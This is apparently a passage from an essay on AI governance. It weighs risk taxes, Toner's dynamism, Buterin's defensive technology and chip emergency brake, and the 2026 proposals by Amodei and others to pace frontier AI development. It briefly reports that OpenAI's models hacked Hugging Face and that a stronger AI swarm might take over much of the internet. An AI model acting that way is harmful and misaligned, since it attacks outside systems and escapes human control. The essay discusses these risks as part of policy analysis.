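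Another commenter objected that under such an outcome one person could have everything while 8 billion lived in misery, since helping them would leave the rich person worse off. The commenter concluded that a government would have to redistribute wealth first, and that this step would contribute most to a good result. The critic agreed, and added that the hard part was designing taxes and competition laws that would still work once superintelligence existed.

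A tax works well for smoke, because officials can measure the damage and correct the rate, but it works badly for a small chance of extinction. Suppose a new model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people, and the government values each life at 10 million dollars. The correct tax is 80 billion dollars. If the real chance is ten times smaller or larger, the correct tax is 8 billion or 800 billion, and officials couldn't learn which figure was right from anything short of the disaster. The government can't wait and sue the company afterwards either. So the market proposal also needs officials to estimate risks in advance, and it lets them set taxes that could stop a company as surely as a ban.

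### Dynamism and defensive technology

In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains much of this quarrel with a distinction from Virginia Postrel's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Postrel favoured "dynamism", a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, over "stasis", a world regulated and engineered for stability. Toner denies that people who worry about AI are simply afraid of technology or risk, but she thinks some of their ideas favour stasis, including Bostrom's worldwide surveillance, the assumption that fewer AI projects would be safer, and a short-lived campaign in 2023 to require licences for training the most advanced models. She also criticises the habit of asking for a "theory of victory", because it encourages people to work towards one fixed end.

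Toner then applies the distinction to AI. She regards human agency as a core part of dynamism, so a lively economy run by machines while people were dead or powerless would not count as dynamic. She therefore thinks the worst risks need a response, and that a response that massively concentrates power would also fail.

Postrel listed five features of rules that suit a dynamic society. Such rules let people act on their own knowledge, apply to simple units that people can combine in many ways, and allow lasting commitments that others can enforce. They also protect criticism and competition, and let people set up competing rules within a general framework. Toner draws on this list to support making AI companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers, encouraging independent auditors, and mostly allowing companies to release models that anyone can run. She adds that some checks should come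 before the release of the most advanced models.

The list is useful because it can be used to check a policy for both kinds of failure. It helps little with an invention that one person could use to kill nearly everyone. Toner thinks humanity would probably be doomed if such inventions exist and no preparation could reduce the danger, but she suspects that the risks of most dangerous technologies depend partly on how well prepared a society is.

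Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, aims to prepare society by speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and don't put one authority in charge. He proposed this in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), which Drago cites, and called it "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include air filters, vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what they read. He reasoned that people who can defend themselves have less need of a powerful protector.

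Air filters show the appeal of this idea. Suppose each person with a new virus would infect three others on average, and filters in shops, schools and offices stop 70 per cent of infections. Each patient then infects an average of 0.9 others, and the outbreak dies out. Nobody has to know who made the virus or watch everyone who might make one, and each owner can install a filter without waiting for a world government.

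Toner likes this approach but can't easily fit it to Postrel's five features, probably because somebody has to choose which inventions to favour. A school that cleans its air also protects people who never enter it, so schools will buy too few filters unless a government pays for some of them. Such a subsidy directs one line of research but leaves people free to live as they please, much like the support for solar power. The government can also withdraw it if the filters don't work. Tools that help both attackers and defenders are harder cases. An AI system that finds flaws in software, for example, helps whoever uses it first.

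Drago applies the same idea to jobs. He wants every worker to have an AI system that learns from her knowledge and acts only for her. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager loses bargaining power when headquarters can extract what she knows. If she owned the system that had learned it, she might keep some of that power. Drago's company builds such systems, so he has a financial interest in the idea, and he admits that they may be unable to compete with full automation. He thinks ordinary people need to get them soon, while they still earn enough to pay for them.

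In January 2025 Buterin suggested adding an emergency brake to his defensive measures, in case weaker measures failed. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved their continued use every week, which would let governments cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to favour one company, but whoever controlled the approvals could still threaten to shut down all the chips.

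### The calls to pace AI in 2026

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stressed that the signatories wanted to be able to slow down later and were not asking for a slowdown now. OpenAI replied that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

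Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that point had come by September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a more capable swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

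An Anthropic co-founder proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. He did not want to stop training new models. He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States would not lose its lead during a slowdown, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

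The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but governments did not. The commentator Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. But by the end of September, the United States and China had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported the accord under the title *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

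On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles, as summarised in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), would require companies to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, submit it to independent tests with a government power to block it, and admit embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and meet set safety standards before advancing further.

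Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, put new releases on hold, and delayed training its next model from November to January. Google, meanwhile, had released four advanced models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the proposal. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that any law would have to pass Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January.

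### Piecemeal correction or central steering?

Amodei's supporters can fairly call pacing a piecemeal reform. Amodei names particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and the loss of control over AI systems, and doesn't say how people should live afterward. A waiting period that applies to every company resembles the limits on working hours that Hayek accepted, and Congress could shorten or repeal the waiting period. Amodei also wants American states to remain free to pass stricter laws, which would allow some comparison between states. Embedded evaluators would make it harder for a company to hide a failure, as Chinese officials hid theirs in 1959.

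The wait also slows development proportionally more when AI takes less time to build. If each generation needs the help of the one before it and takes 180 days to build, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 8 per cent longer and a 90-day wait makes it 50 per cent longer. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, a company could produce a new generation every 24 days with the 14-day wait, or about 15 a year, but fewer than four a year with the 90-day wait. The rule therefore interferes modestly with development at its present speed and strongly with the runaway acceleration that Amodei fears, so it targets a specific danger quite closely.

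Critics see a central plan in it. In August, David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had already attacked a related idea for an AI standards body, comparing it to the office where Americans queue for driving licences, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He expected delays, a Chinese victory, and rules that protected the largest companies. Freedom Bunker's account of the November essay quotes the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complained that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without discussing how to control the officials who could switch it off. Both sources are partisan, but Popper and Hayek had similar worries. An agency that can extend the waiting period as it sees fit doesn't give companies the known rules that Hayek wanted. It can also take credit for every year without a disaster, while patients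 who die because a cure came late can't complain because they will never know that the delay was the cause.

Amodei's wish to keep China behind is also more than a safety measure, because it means choosing who should lead. The coordination he wants would need an enforcer, since a company or country that ignores an agreement to slow down gains an advantage. When Sweden switched to driving on the right, everyone had to change together, but afterwards no driver could gain by staying on the left. If an agreement to slow down covers the whole world, its enforcer needs power over the whole world.

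Other critics find the proposal too weak. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the audits would be effective. He says companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect their trade secrets. If he is right, the first step is already failing at the task that matters most for correcting errors.

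Whether pacing is piecemeal therefore depends on which part of it a government adopts. A national waiting period with a fixed length and an end date is piecemeal, especially if the law also specifies what evidence would count against it. Evaluators could record when they discover each dangerous behaviour in a new model. Congress would have a reason to shorten the wait to 14 days if evaluators found nothing after the second week in several models in a row, and to lengthen it if they were still finding dangerous behaviours in the twelfth week. An international body that could hold back all AI research for as long as it judged necessary would be much closer to steering, even if it had no destination in mind, because it would decide which futures people could try.

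| Proposal | Fixed destination? | Can people reverse it? | Who can object? | What would reveal an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's umpire | No | Yes, by changing the rules | Voters, courts and companies | Trials of new laws, though slow harm may break no rule |
| Barnett and colleagues' full automation | Yes | Not once machines do all the work, in their view | Anyone, but only to cause delay | Falling wages, perhaps too late to respond |
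| MacAskill's viatopia | No, only a waystation | Mostly, but its institutions should be hard to overturn | He doesn't say | The judgement of an ideal observer whom nobody can consult |
| Markets with corrective taxes | No | Taxes yes, catastrophes no | Voters, and buyers in proportion to their money | Business losses and measurable harm, but not rare disasters |
| Toner's dynamism | No | Yes, through competition and new rules | Anyone, including whistleblowers | Audits, criticism and rival experiments |
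| Buterin's defensive technology | No | Subsidies yes, inventions no | Anyone who declines to use it | Tests against simulated attacks |
| Amodei's pacing | No | A national law yes, lost time no | American voters and companies, but few people elsewhere | What evaluators find during the wait |

Most of these proposals would give Americans far more say than anyone else. A farmer in Nigeria can't vote for the Congress that would set a waiting period, and she owns no shares in the companies that would observe it. Yet she might go without a malaria treatment if they moved too slowly, or be the victim of a catastrophe if they moved too fast. An international agreement could give her government a say, but a wider agreement would leave fewer places where people were trying other approaches.
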